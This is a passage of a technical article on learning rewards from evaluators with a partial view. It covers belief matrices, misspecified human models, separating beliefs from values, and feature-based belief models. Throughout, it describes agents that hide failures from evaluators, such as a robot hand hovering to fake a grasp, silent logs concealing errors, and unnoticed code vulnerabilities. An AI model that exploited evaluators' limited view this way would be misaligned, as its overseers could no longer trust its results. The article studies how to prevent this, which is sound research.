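| True confidence | Error in the inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% too large |
| 67% | 6% too large |
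| 55% | 25% too large |
| 52% | 100% too large |

The zero-ambiguity condition applies to the true matrix, which the developer doesn't have. A wrong matrix can make an ambiguity seem to disappear. In one case of the robot that sweeps or idles out of view, both activities last equally long and every absence gives the same equation. The evaluator then thinks the two activities are equally likely, and values a one-step absence at 0.5 and a two-step absence at 1.

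But a developer who thinks the evaluator considers a one-step absence 55% likely to be idling will get two different equations, whose only solution gives sweeping and idling a value of 0.5 each. The true values are 2 and −1. Any wrong figure for the one-step absence would give the same solution. It fits the feedback perfectly, so the developer can't tell from the data that the comparison between sweeping and idling came entirely from the mistake.

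As a partial safeguard, the developer can compute the smallest stretching factor of the assumed matrix. If this factor is larger than any plausible error in the assumed beliefs, the true matrix has no ambiguity either.

### A correction that does worse than none

A wrong correction can lead to worse behaviour than no correction. Suppose the two-action example has a third action, c, which is worth 2.5 and which the evaluator can clearly see when the agent takes it. As before, a is worth −1 and b is worth 2, so the agent should choose c. The software has a record of what the evaluator saw. From the evaluator's choices, it learns that they value an apparent a at 0, an apparent b at 1 and c at 2.5 (with the usual constant set so that c has its true value).

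Suppose the developer thinks that the evaluator is 60% confident in what they see, when the true figure is two thirds. The software then solves

- 0.6 · G(a) + 0.4 · G(b) = 0
- 0.4 · G(a) + 0.6 · G(b) = 1

and gets −2 for a and 3 for b. The agent wrongly chooses b and loses 0.5. Naive learning values b at 1 and correctly chooses c.

| Confidence the developer assumes | Inferred value of b | Agent's choice |
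|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5.5 | b |
| 60% | 3.0 | b |
| 67% (correct) | 2.0 | c |
| 75% | 1.5 | c |
| 100% (naive learning) | 1.0 | c |

Naive learning amounts to assuming that the evaluator is certain of what they see. A developer who overestimates the evaluator's confidence therefore corrects too little, but does no worse than naive learning. If the developer underestimates it, the error can be arbitrarily large, because the inferred value of b grows without bound as the assumed confidence falls towards 50%.

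Naive learning can also choose the wrong action. If c were worth 1.2, b would be the best action and naive learning would miss it, while an agent that assumed any confidence between 50% and 85% would choose b. A developer who is unsure what evaluators believe could calculate b's value for a range of beliefs instead of assuming one. Confidence between 60% and 75% puts b's value between 1.5 and 3. If c is worth 2.5, the developer can't tell from the feedback whether b is better than c, and so knows it is worth showing evaluators a clear view of b.

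### Wrong models of people in general

The belief matrix is one part of the software's model of the evaluator. Researchers have also studied the effects of errors in any part of such a model, with results that look contradictory at first. Most of this work is on inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers a person's reward from their actions rather than their judgements.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, contains one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any model of the person, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones,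 but whose reward the software infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only in tiny windows around the actions in the data. In the paper's example, this person gives a billion times more weight to actions in one of these windows if their reward parameter is below 0.001. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

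The good news needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, says roughly that as the reward parameters move in one direction, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. The log of its probability also has to curve by at least some amount c. On average over possible datasets, it then holds that

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

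The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Better models of people therefore guarantee better rewards, as long as c is not tiny.

When evaluators have only a partial view, c can be small. In the two-action example, comparing an apparent a with an apparent b gives one ninth of the curvature that an evaluator who saw everything would give at the same choice probability, so the bound is nine times weaker. The reason is the same as for X being 9 in the theorem of Lang and colleagues.

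Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for people with false beliefs about how the environment works. The divergence is at most a constant times the error in the believed transition probabilities, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, it is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 allows a divergence of 10. For comparison, the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that picks at random among five actions is only 1.6. The bound therefore shows that the harm shrinks with the error, but it doesn't show that a small error does little harm.

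Their experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who trusted their own control too much, who were short-sighted, or who were still learning the task, in small grid worlds or the Lunar Lander game. In every case, small departures from the assumed model led to small errors in the reward. They also collected flights from ten real people and trained a program to imitate their play. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect player and mixed in more and more of the imitation, and the reward estimate improved steadily.

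This last test was fairly easy, because the only unknown was the landing pad's location and each step moved the model directly towards the behaviour that had produced the data. A developer revising a theory of what evaluators believe has no guarantee that each revision will move the theory in the right direction.

Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion in two theoretical papers. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they ask which mistakes the software can make about a person and still learn a reward whose best policies are the right ones, given unlimited data. If it assumes that the person is perfect, it succeeds only if that is true. If it assumes the usual noisy rule, of which the sigmoid rule is the two-option case, it succeeds with anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. A false belief can make a person fail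 this condition, as with the trusting evaluator in the CUDA task, who usually prefers a hidden failure to a logged one although the hidden failure is worse.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong γ or wrong transition probabilities. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a small mistake of this kind can cause a large error, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that it can. It measures the error on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the mistake in γ or the transition probabilities, the software cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. If the person's behaviour may differ even slightly from a model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, the software cannot guarantee an error below 1. A wrong β does no harm,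 which is consistent with the earlier finding that β only rescales the returns.

Such a tiny difference can matter, for example, when preferences are weak. Two people with weak but opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a slight error in the model is enough to mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even when all rewards have the same overall size, because most of a reward can consist of parts that don't affect which policy is better.

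Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. They add that usually no single reward fits the data best, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits. However, Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every conceivable reward, and they ran no experiments to measure how often the bad cases occur. They suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward isn't ruled out.

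The theorem of Lang and colleagues is consistent with these results because it measures error relative to the size of the returns, which can be a lenient standard. If luck changes the return by 100 and the agent's choices change it by only 1, an error that is small relative to the returns can still reverse the ranking of the policies.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various irrationalities and inferred their rewards with software that either knew which irrationality it was dealing with or always assumed that people choose by the usual noisy rule. Assuming the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the differences between irrationalities did when the software knew about them. One simulated person looks at most four steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because the better one is out of sight. Software that assumes the person saw both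 rewards concludes that the nearby one is not much worse. It could make the same mistake about an evaluator who has only a partial view.

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Chan and colleagues also found that the errors shrink as the model of the person improves. But they also cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who showed that being wrong about which options a person was choosing among can sometimes be catastrophic. A wrong belief matrix is a related mistake, since it misstates what each option meant to the evaluator.

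The most recent of these bounds, by Zolnouri and Cayci, applies to comparisons made under a partial view. The part of their bound that comes from wrong beliefs grows with the square root of the belief error, so to halve it, the developer has to cut the belief error to a quarter. Further comparisons bring little improvement beyond a number proportional to 1 divided by the belief error, which is some multiple of 100 when the error is 1%.

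Their bound allows some ambiguity, but it gives little weight to errors in directions that the compared trajectories hardly test. It also multiplies the belief error by a factor that grows exponentially with trajectory length. For ten steps, with features and reward weights of size 1, this factor is about 485 million, so the bound is useful for showing how the error scales but not for estimating its size. The result also assumes that the past stops influencing the environment quickly enough for belief errors to fade. Zolnouri and Cayci warn that this condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic tasks, and installing software is close to deterministic.

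### Evaluators who believe different things

Developers usually collect judgements from many people, but Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed values. They justify this by citing cases where a written policy guides the evaluators' choices. Such a policy may get people to apply the same values, but they may still draw different conclusions when a log doesn't show the outcome.

The robot hand illustrates what happens when a developer pools judgements from evaluators with different beliefs. Suppose half the evaluators are trusting and think an apparent grasp is 80% likely to be real, while the other half are sceptical and think it is 20% likely. All of them value a grasp at 1 and a hover or a miss at 0. The developer pools their comparisons of an apparent grasp with a visible miss, uses the average belief of 50%, and correctly assumes that a hover is worth the same as a miss.

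| β | How often the group prefers the apparent grasp | Inferred value of a grasp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.55 |

The average belief works well when the evaluators are noisy but not when they are careful. Careful, trusting evaluators already choose the apparent grasp almost every time, so their stronger conviction can barely raise the group's rate of choosing it, while the sceptics' doubts still lower that rate.

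Developers can check for this. Suppose the evaluators, with β = 5, also see a clear grasp from the side. As a group, they prefer the clear grasp to the apparent one 86% of the time, and the apparent one to the miss 86% of the time. One person with a single belief who chose at those rates would prefer the clear grasp to the miss 97% of the time, but the mixed group does so 99.3% of the time. With enough data, developers could tell from this mismatch that no single belief matrix fits the standard choice model, but not whether the problem was the beliefs or the choice model.

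Pooling does more damage if different people judge different things. Suppose the trusting evaluators judge attempts to pick up a cup and the sceptical ones judge attempts to pick up a ball. The trusting group values an apparent grasp at 0.8, and the sceptical group values one at 0.2. If the software assumes everyone holds the average belief of 50%, it calculates that picking up the cup is worth 1.6 and picking up the ball 0.4, although everyone values them equally. Assigning evaluators to clips at random would prevent this error, since the same mix of people would then judge both objects.

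Averaging also discards useful information. If the developer keeps the two groups apart and knows what each believes, their choices give two equations:

- trusting: 0.8 · G(grasp) + 0.2 · G(hover) − G(miss) = 0.8
- sceptical: 0.2 · G(grasp) + 0.8 · G(hover) − G(miss) = 0.2

Combining the two groups' feedback shows that a grasp is worth 1 more than a miss and that a hover is worth the same as a miss. Neither group's feedback is enough alone, and using the average belief leaves the original ambiguity. Evaluators who disagree about what happened can therefore reveal more about their shared values than evaluators who agree, even if none of them sees a hover clearly.

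However, this works only if the evaluators share their values, and the comparisons cannot confirm that. A trusting evaluator who values a grasp at only 0.25 would value the apparent grasp at 0.8 · 0.25 = 0.2, as the sceptic does, and so would make the same choices.

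## Can the belief be learned from the same feedback as the values?

Feedback alone cannot separate what evaluators believe (B) from what they value (G), because their choices depend only on the product B·G. Lang and colleagues suggest that developers could try to learn a model of evaluators' beliefs instead of writing one down. But more feedback of the same kind only makes the estimate of the product more precise. To separate beliefs from values, a developer needs an assumption about the evaluators or information from outside their ratings.

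### One rating, two explanations

Suppose an evaluator scores runs of a software installation, and each score equals the return they expect. A failed installation is worth 0 to them. One run leaves a silent log, and they give it a 6. If t is the probability they assign to a success and w is what a success is worth to them, then

t · w = 6

An evaluator who is 60% sure of a success worth 10 would give the same score as one who is 80% sure of a success worth 7.5. The difference matters if the agent could do another job worth 8 instead, because a reliable installation is the better choice only if success is worth 10.

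Silent logs from other packages do not determine the belief or the values. If the evaluator trusts all silent logs equally and gives a second package a 3, then the first package is worth twice as much as the second, but both values remain unknown. In the CUDA task, feedback on the five possible logs provides four differences in expected return, while the belief matrix has 35 free entries. Even if evaluators rule out everything that doesn't fit the log, three unknown beliefs remain, in addition to the unknown rewards.

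As with the side view of the robot hand, the developer can fix the scale by also showing runs whose outcome is plain. If the evaluator gives open successes a 10 and open failures a 0, then

t = (silent log − open failure) / (open success − open failure) = (6 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 60%

If single scores typically vary by 2 points, the developer could estimate t to within about 2.5 percentage points from 100 scores of each kind of log. The developer can also estimate t from comparisons, even without knowing β. Suppose evaluators prefer the silent log to an open failure 77% of the time, and an open success to the silent log 69% of the time. Under the sigmoid rule, these rates imply differences of 1.2/β and 0.8/β. β cancels, so t is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8), or 60% again.

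### An outcome nobody sees openly

The method fails if the silent log may hide something that evaluators never see in plain view. Suppose the agent may have hidden an error, and the evaluator considers this worse than an open failure by some penalty h. A success is still worth 10 and an open failure 0, so the score of 6 now means that

10t − h(1 − t) = 6

| Penalty for hiding the error | Trust that fits the score |
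|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 80% |

The penalty applies only to hidden errors, so failures that evaluators can see don't reveal its size. Software that assumed a penalty of 0 would fit every score perfectly, and an agent trained on the resulting reward would have no incentive to report its errors.

Lang and Forré point out a related requirement that applies even when the developer knows the evaluators' beliefs. Evaluators must sometimes believe that a bad feature is present, or their feedback cannot reflect how bad it is. To fix the scale with open examples, evaluators must sometimes be certain that the feature is present.

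### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give reasons to doubt that the simplest combination of beliefs and values that fits a person's behaviour is the true one. They describe the person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, including the effects of all the person's biases and false beliefs. For every possible reward, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour, for example one that ignores the reward and always acts the same way. Without assumptions about the planner, anything an agent does will have at least half the largest possible regret under some reward that fits.

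They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations are then among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person wants exactly what they do and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst action.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation must also contain enough to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, because it must also specify each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate. They support this with qualitative arguments. They prove that every explanation has a counterpart of similar length, in which the reward is reversed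 and the planner seeks the worst result by that reward. The proofs assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary ones can.

Belief-aware learning rules out some of these explanations because it fixes the choice model. But if the beliefs are completely unconstrained, reversing both the beliefs and the values still produces the same scores. For example, an evaluator might read every success message as a failure and every failure message as a success, and think a silent log is 60% likely to mean failure. If they value failures at 10 and successes at 0, they give the same scores of 10, 0 and 6 as before. Only the assumption that people read plain messages correctly excludes this evaluator. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hope that a few of them would make it possible to learn the rest from data.

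### Learning people's mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions achieve. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged how often a move would go wrong. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each kind of person's actions from the rewards, then used it to infer unknown rewards.

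They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Because the mirror image also satisfies this, they needed a further assumption. In one version, the software knew the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. In the other, it knew none but started from a network trained to plan perfectly, on the assumption that people are close to optimal. The table shows how much of the highest possible reward an agent earned by acting on the inferred rewards:

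| Simulated people | Assume noisy rationality | Learn, most rewards known | Learn, starting from perfect planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Overconfident about their moves, noisy | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Underconfident about their moves, noisy | 91% | 91% | 92% |

Without known rewards or the head start, learning everything together earned 3%. Learning did better than the standard assumption on average, but it helped little with the two noisy groups in the table, whose mistakes came from false beliefs. The network also planned imprecisely. When the people were optimal, exact planning earned 98%, against 87% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that for the foreseeable future, software will need something between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

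For ratings, the corresponding assumptions would be that evaluators draw similar conclusions from similar logs, and that the developer knows how much the evaluators value some outcomes.

### What economists learned about bets

Economists meet the same problem when they infer beliefs from bets. Someone who is indifferent between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if it stays dry seems to think rain is 50% likely. But if money would be worth twice as much to them in the rain, because they would need a taxi, they must think rain is 33% likely. Economists call this state-dependent utility because the value of the prize depends on what happens.

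Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, reports a common view that the problem can be solved only if people can influence what happens, but argues against it. An evaluator can't influence what has already happened in a clip, so if that view is right, their choices would not reveal their beliefs.

Another way to separate beliefs from values is to change what people know. In *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a talk at UC Irvine, Lu assumed that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that new information doesn't change their tastes. Under these assumptions, people's choices before and after they receive information identify both their beliefs and their values. *Bayesian Identification*, published in the *American Economic Review*, shows that choices under two levels of information are enough. If the researcher knows how the information relates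 to the truth, one level is enough.

Applied to the silent log, this idea can reveal the penalty for a hidden error that nobody sees. Suppose the developer adds the result of a quick test, which passes after 90% of successes and 30% of hidden failures. Evaluators who know these rates and use Bayes' rule would give the following scores:

| Shown with the silent log | 60% trust, no penalty | 80% trust, penalty of 10 |
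|---|---|---|
| No test result | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Test passed | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Test failed | 1.8 | −2.7 |

The scores after a failed test separate the two explanations, but real evaluators may not update their trust as the model assumes. Suppose an evaluator with 60% trust and no penalty reacts too weakly and gives a score of 4 after the failed test. From that score and the original 6, the software would infer that the evaluator has 39% trust and values a hidden failure at about +3.5. The score after a passed test would help check this inference, since the same assumptions must explain all three scores.

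### Asking evaluators what they think happened

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recommends asking people for probabilities directly. He shows why with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many proposers offer half. This can be a selfish proposer's best offer, although researchers had taken it as a sign of fairness. If a selfish proposer has $10 and thinks the chance of acceptance rises evenly from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of everything, they would expect to earn $2.50 on average by offering $5, and $2.40 by offering $4 or $6. Of the six combinations of values and beliefs that Manski considers, four lead to an even split.

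Researchers can ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they believe. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) explains how economists fit models to these answers and people's choices together. A person who saves a lot may be patient or may expect a small state pension, and asking about the expected pension helps to separate the two. Similarly, if an evaluator sees a silent log, puts the chance of success at 60% and gives a score of 6, they value a success at 10, provided that a failure is worth 0. Manski also suggests letting people state a range if they cannot give a single figure. An answer of 60–80% would put the value between 7.5 and 10.

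There is fairly good evidence that people can answer such questions. Manski reports that American workers in 1994 put their average chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15–16%, and that 13–15% of a new sample had none in 1995. But they did much worse on burglary, expecting 16–17% when the rate was 3–5%. Teenagers aged 15 and 16 gave themselves a 20% chance of dying before age 20, although the historical rate was 0.4%.

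Mistakes like these do not harm belief-aware learning if people really believe them, because the software needs the evaluator's belief whether or not it is true. They could do harm if evaluators state one probability but score by another. Manski mostly assumes that stated probabilities reflect people's beliefs, and the accuracy of those probabilities doesn't show that people act on them. If an evaluator stated 70% trust but scored by 60%, the software would value a success at 8.6 instead of 10.

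Developers can test evaluators' stated trust on the kinds of outcomes that evaluators sometimes see. Scores for visible successes and failures show how much evaluators value each, so developers can calculate the trust implied by the score for a log that hides the outcome and compare it with the stated figure. Agreement on many such logs would give some reason to believe evaluators' answers about hidden errors, though small mistakes in stated trust matter more there because the penalty is inferred from it. If a success is worth 10 and a log scores 6, stated trust of 80% implies a penalty of 10 for failure, but if the true figure were 75%, the penalty would be 6.

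Asking evaluators what they believe takes little effort, but it can change their scores or their answers. A question about hidden errors may make an evaluator suspicious of the next log. Asking after the score avoids affecting that score, but someone who has just given a 6 may state a belief of 60% to seem consistent. To measure the effect on later scores, the developer could question a random half of the evaluators and compare the two halves.

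Payment can encourage honest answers. One scheme pays 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An evaluator who believes a success is 60% likely expects to earn 0.76 by saying so, 0.72 by saying 80% and 0.60 by saying 100%. Manski notes that survey researchers rarely use such schemes, partly because they often cannot verify what happened, but a developer with a complete record of the run often can. The scheme assumes that people maximise their average payment, whereas someone who dislikes risk would move their answer towards 50%.

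Koşar and O'Dea warn that unless researchers model how people form their expectations, they have to assume that those expectations stay the same in new circumstances. A developer who introduces a new kind of log would therefore need to ask evaluators again what they expect.

### Recording what evaluators looked at

A program can record which files evaluators opened and for how long, at almost no extra cost per rating. This mainly corrects wrong assumptions about what evaluators saw. Suppose 100 evaluators receive a silent log from a run that failed, and ratings go from 0 for a failure to 10 for a success. Thirty open the error file and give a 0, while the other 70 see only the log and give a 6, so the average is 4.2. Software that treats all 100 as having seen only the log would estimate that evaluators believe a run with a silent log has a 42% chance of having succeeded, when the 70 who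 saw only the log put it at 60%.

Even with the record, the 60% describes only people who chose not to check. Suspicious evaluators are more likely to open the file, so those who leave it closed are probably more trusting than the whole group. To avoid this bias, the developer could open the file automatically for a random half of the evaluators and prevent the rest from opening it.

The best evidence for this approach comes from search engines, where estimating which results users looked at made their clicks more useful. But an evaluator can open a file without reading it, or read it without understanding it. Neither clicks nor eye movements show what the evaluator concluded. Evaluators who know the program is recording them may also open files just to appear careful.

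### Test items with known values

An evaluator gives a silent log the same score whether the installation worked or failed, so a developer can't infer the evaluator's belief from the true outcome alone. A test item measures belief only if the developer also knows how much the evaluator values each outcome.

One way to separate beliefs from values is to prescribe the values. The developer could ask evaluators to score only whether the task succeeded, with 10 points for a success and 0 for any failure. An evaluator who gives a silent log an 8 then believes there is an 80% chance that the task succeeded. If the same evaluator gives that log a 6 when judging by their own values, and a success is worth 10 to them, a hidden error must be worth −10, because 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. The developer can work this out without showing the evaluator any hidden errors.

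The lander study did something similar with real people, whose goal the researchers knew. Shah and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Even with seven known tasks for each unknown one, their software learned little that helped with false beliefs about moves. But it had to learn a whole planning process, while a test of silent logs may require estimating only one probability.

Test items take effort to design, and each kind of log requires its own. An evaluator who knows that a test item has a right answer may also read the log more carefully than usual, and the developer would then overestimate the caution or knowledge behind their ordinary ratings. Some evaluators may also mark down a suspected hidden error despite instructions to set their own values aside.

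### Inspecting a sample in full

The developer can also pay evaluators to inspect some runs in full, including the commands and any discarded messages, so that they see errors missing from the logs. If they give a fully inspected success a 10 and a hidden failure a −10, their score of 6 for a silent log implies that they think the run had an 80% chance of being a success.

The sample may miss rare problems. If 1% of runs contain a hidden failure, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. The developer can search the full record for known tricks, such as commands that discard errors, but can find unfamiliar ones only by inspecting more widely. Evaluators who see the results of inspection also trust later silent logs less, so separate groups should score the two views.

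How much of a budget to spend on inspection depends on its size. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off by training a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer two-choice questions. An accurate label cost $1 in their invented currency, and a cheap, less reliable one cost $0.10. The model trained on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones. The table shows the best division they found at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions:

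| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, buying accurate labels for the questions the model was least sure about also raised accuracy slightly, from 77% to 79%. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On a separate test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on the fewest examples OpenAI's service allowed, so cheap labels gave no further benefit.

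Mallen and Belrose took their cheap labels from small language models, not from people with a partial view. Such people may all overrate logs that show no errors. Mallen and Belrose used no belief model, so the accurate labels had to correct any such shared error during training. A developer could also use the inspected runs to estimate how much evaluators trust these logs, then use that estimate to correct thousands of cheap scores.

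Full inspection works only if someone can judge what they see, which may not be true of a long mathematical proof.

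## Can a belief be modelled without listing every possible state of the world?

A developer can replace the enormous belief matrix with a short list of features, the properties of the agent's behaviour that matter to the evaluator. A code reviewer, for example, asks whether a program is secure, works and is easy to read, rather than considering every way it might run. Lang and Forré build their theory on this idea. They represent the evaluator's belief after an observation as one number per feature, which measures how strongly the evaluator thinks that feature is present.

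Studies of reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, give the idea some support. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes breaking a reward model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The language model GPT-4o then read the texts that activated each feature and described what they had in common. Some features tended to be active in responses that people prefer, including one for ethical considerations and one for structured, analytical content such as calculations. Describable properties therefore predict people's preferences to some extent, though people may not have had those properties in mind when they chose.

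### The four parts of a belief model

A belief model in Lang and Forré's sense has four parts:

- a set of features
- the true strengths λ(τ), which give how strongly each feature is present in trajectory τ
- the believed strengths ε(o), which give how strongly the evaluator thinks each feature is present after seeing observation o
- the permitted values V, which are all the lists of values that the evaluator might hold, with one value per feature

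If the evaluator's values are v₁, v₂ and so on, then

G(τ) = Σ vᵢ · λᵢ(τ), summing over all features i

value the evaluator places on o = Σ vᵢ · εᵢ(o)

The same values appear in both lines, so feedback on what the evaluator believed can tell us the worth of what happened.

The belief matrix is a special case. If the features are the states, then λ counts the agent's visits to each state, discounted as before, and ε gives the number of visits the evaluator expects. With ten states, this takes ten numbers per observation instead of up to 10²⁰. Feature beliefs also cover cases that a belief matrix cannot. For example, the reader of a proof may believe that every step is sound and that the conclusion is false, although no possible proof has both properties.

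The developer must be able to assess the features without knowing the evaluator's values. Lang and Forré point out that a model can always be built with a single feature, "goodness", whose true strength is the return and whose believed strength is the value the evaluator places on the observation. This model is correct but useless, because the developer would already have to know the return of every trajectory to fill in the true strengths.

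### A code reviewer who misses a vulnerability

Lang and Forré illustrate their theory with a code review. The features are whether a program has a security vulnerability, whether it has a syntax error, whether it is simple and whether it is valid, meaning that it does what the user asked. Suppose the reviewer values these at −5, −2, 1 and 3 and scores four programs (the values, programs and scores are invented):

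| Program | Features it has | Features the reviewer believes it has | True return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Syntax error, simple | Syntax error, simple | −1 | −1 |
| B | Simple, valid | Simple, valid | 4 | 4 |
| C | Valid | Valid | 3 | 3 |
| D | Vulnerability, valid | Valid | −2 | 3 |

Naive learning assumes that the reviewer saw the vulnerability in program D. C and D differ only in that vulnerability and got the same score, so naive learning assigns the vulnerability a value of 0. It gets the other three values right and predicts all four scores exactly, so the developer sees no sign of the error.

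Belief-aware learning uses the features that the reviewer believed each program had. None of these features is a vulnerability, so the scores fit equally well whether a vulnerability is worth −5, 0 or 100. The software learns the other three values but cannot determine this one. A fitting procedure biased toward values near 0 would then set it to 0, the same wrong answer that naive learning gives.

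Another program, E, is valid and has a vulnerability, like D, but the reviewer notices E's vulnerability and gives E a score of −2. E scores 5 less than C, and the reviewer believes the two differ only in the vulnerability. Belief-aware learning therefore assigns a vulnerability a value of −5 and corrects D's return from 3 to −2, although the reviewer never noticed D's vulnerability.

In naive learning, D and E have the same features but scores of 3 and −2, so no single set of values can produce both. Least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, fits their average score of 0.5 and so assigns a vulnerability a value of −2.5. An agent trained on that value would submit a valid program with a vulnerability, at 0.5, rather than submit nothing, at 0. If the reviewer noticed only one vulnerability in ten, naive learning would assign each vulnerability a value of −0.5.

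The reviewer can also reveal the value of a vulnerability by imagining one. Instead of E, suppose the fifth program, F, is valid and secure, but the reviewer wrongly believes it has a vulnerability and gives it a −2. Belief-aware learning draws the same conclusion as from E, because it depends only on what the reviewer believed. Naive learning goes badly wrong:

| Feature | True value | Naive, with E | Naive, with F | Belief-aware, with either |
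|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Syntax error | −2 | −2 | −4.5 | −2 |
| Simple | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Valid | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

With F included, naive learning treats vulnerabilities as good. This is because D, which has a vulnerability, scored 3, while the two secure programs whose only feature is validity scored 3 and −2, an average of 0.5.

### When the feedback settles the return

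The general result again describes what the feedback leaves open. Put the true strengths in a matrix Λ with a row for each trajectory, and the believed strengths in a matrix E with a row for each observation. If two lists of permitted values lead to the same feedback, their difference d changes no observation's value, so E·d = 0. Its effect on the returns is Λ·d. Lang and Forré therefore obtain

ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

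This is the set of all Λ·d where d is in both V and the kernel of E. The formula assumes that V is a linear space, which is true when the only restrictions require certain features to have the same value. It also assumes that the value of each observation is known. Comparisons reveal only differences between these values, but the developer can fix the scale by including an empty submission that has none of the features. If the features are the states and any values are permitted, the formula gives the same ambiguity as the earlier theorem about belief matrices.

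With programs A to D, the kernel of E contains only changes to the value of a vulnerability. Such a change affects only the return of D, so the feedback determines the returns of A, B and C but not how bad D is.

Lang and Forré call a model complete if its ambiguity contains only zero. When any values are permitted, a model is complete exactly when the believed strengths span the true ones. One can then produce each trajectory's list of true strengths by adding and subtracting multiples of lists that the evaluator believed at some point. Combining the scores in the same way gives the trajectory's return.

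The reviewer doesn't have to be certain of a flaw for this to work. Suppose they only suspect a vulnerability in E, with a strength of 0.2. They then value E at 3 − 0.2 · 5 = 2. With the features in their original order, we can produce the true strengths of D from the believed strengths of E and C:

(1, 0, 0, 1) = 5 · (0.2, 0, 0, 1) − 4 · (0, 0, 0, 1)

The return of D is therefore 5 · 2 − 4 · 3 = −2. But weak suspicions make the result more sensitive to errors. A developer who assumed a strength of 0.25 would value a vulnerability at −4, and one who assumed 0.1 would value it at −10.

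Completeness requires evaluators to notice every possible flaw at least once, though that may not be enough. If a reviewer who suspects a vulnerability always suspects a syntax error just as strongly, the developer can learn from their scores only that the two flaws together are worth −7. The developer could then score programs with both flaws or neither, but not programs with only one.

Features make this requirement much easier to meet than if every trajectory had its own unrelated return. The reviewer only needs to notice a vulnerability somewhere, perhaps in a short program where the developer planted an obvious one, and the software can apply the same value to vulnerabilities in long programs that nobody could review properly. But this only works if the flaw is equally bad in both places. If a vulnerability lowers the return by 5 in a practice exercise and by 50 in a bank's login page,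 the model needs separate features for the two, and the reviewer must sometimes notice each kind.

The software infers the reviewer's values from the scores and the believed strengths alone, but it also needs the true strengths to score a new program. If the developer's tools miss the vulnerability in D, the software gives D a 3 even though it has correctly learned that a vulnerability takes 5 points off a program's score. Belief-aware learning therefore depends on a source of information about the features that is better than the evaluator's own judgement.

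### Replacing the true model with a richer one

Developers are unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré show that they can use a different model if it covers the true one. Let Λ̂, Ê and V̂ belong to the developer's model. It covers the true model if, for every list of values v that the evaluator might hold, there is a permitted list v̂ in the developer's model with

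Λ̂·v̂ = Λ·v and Ê·v̂ = E·v

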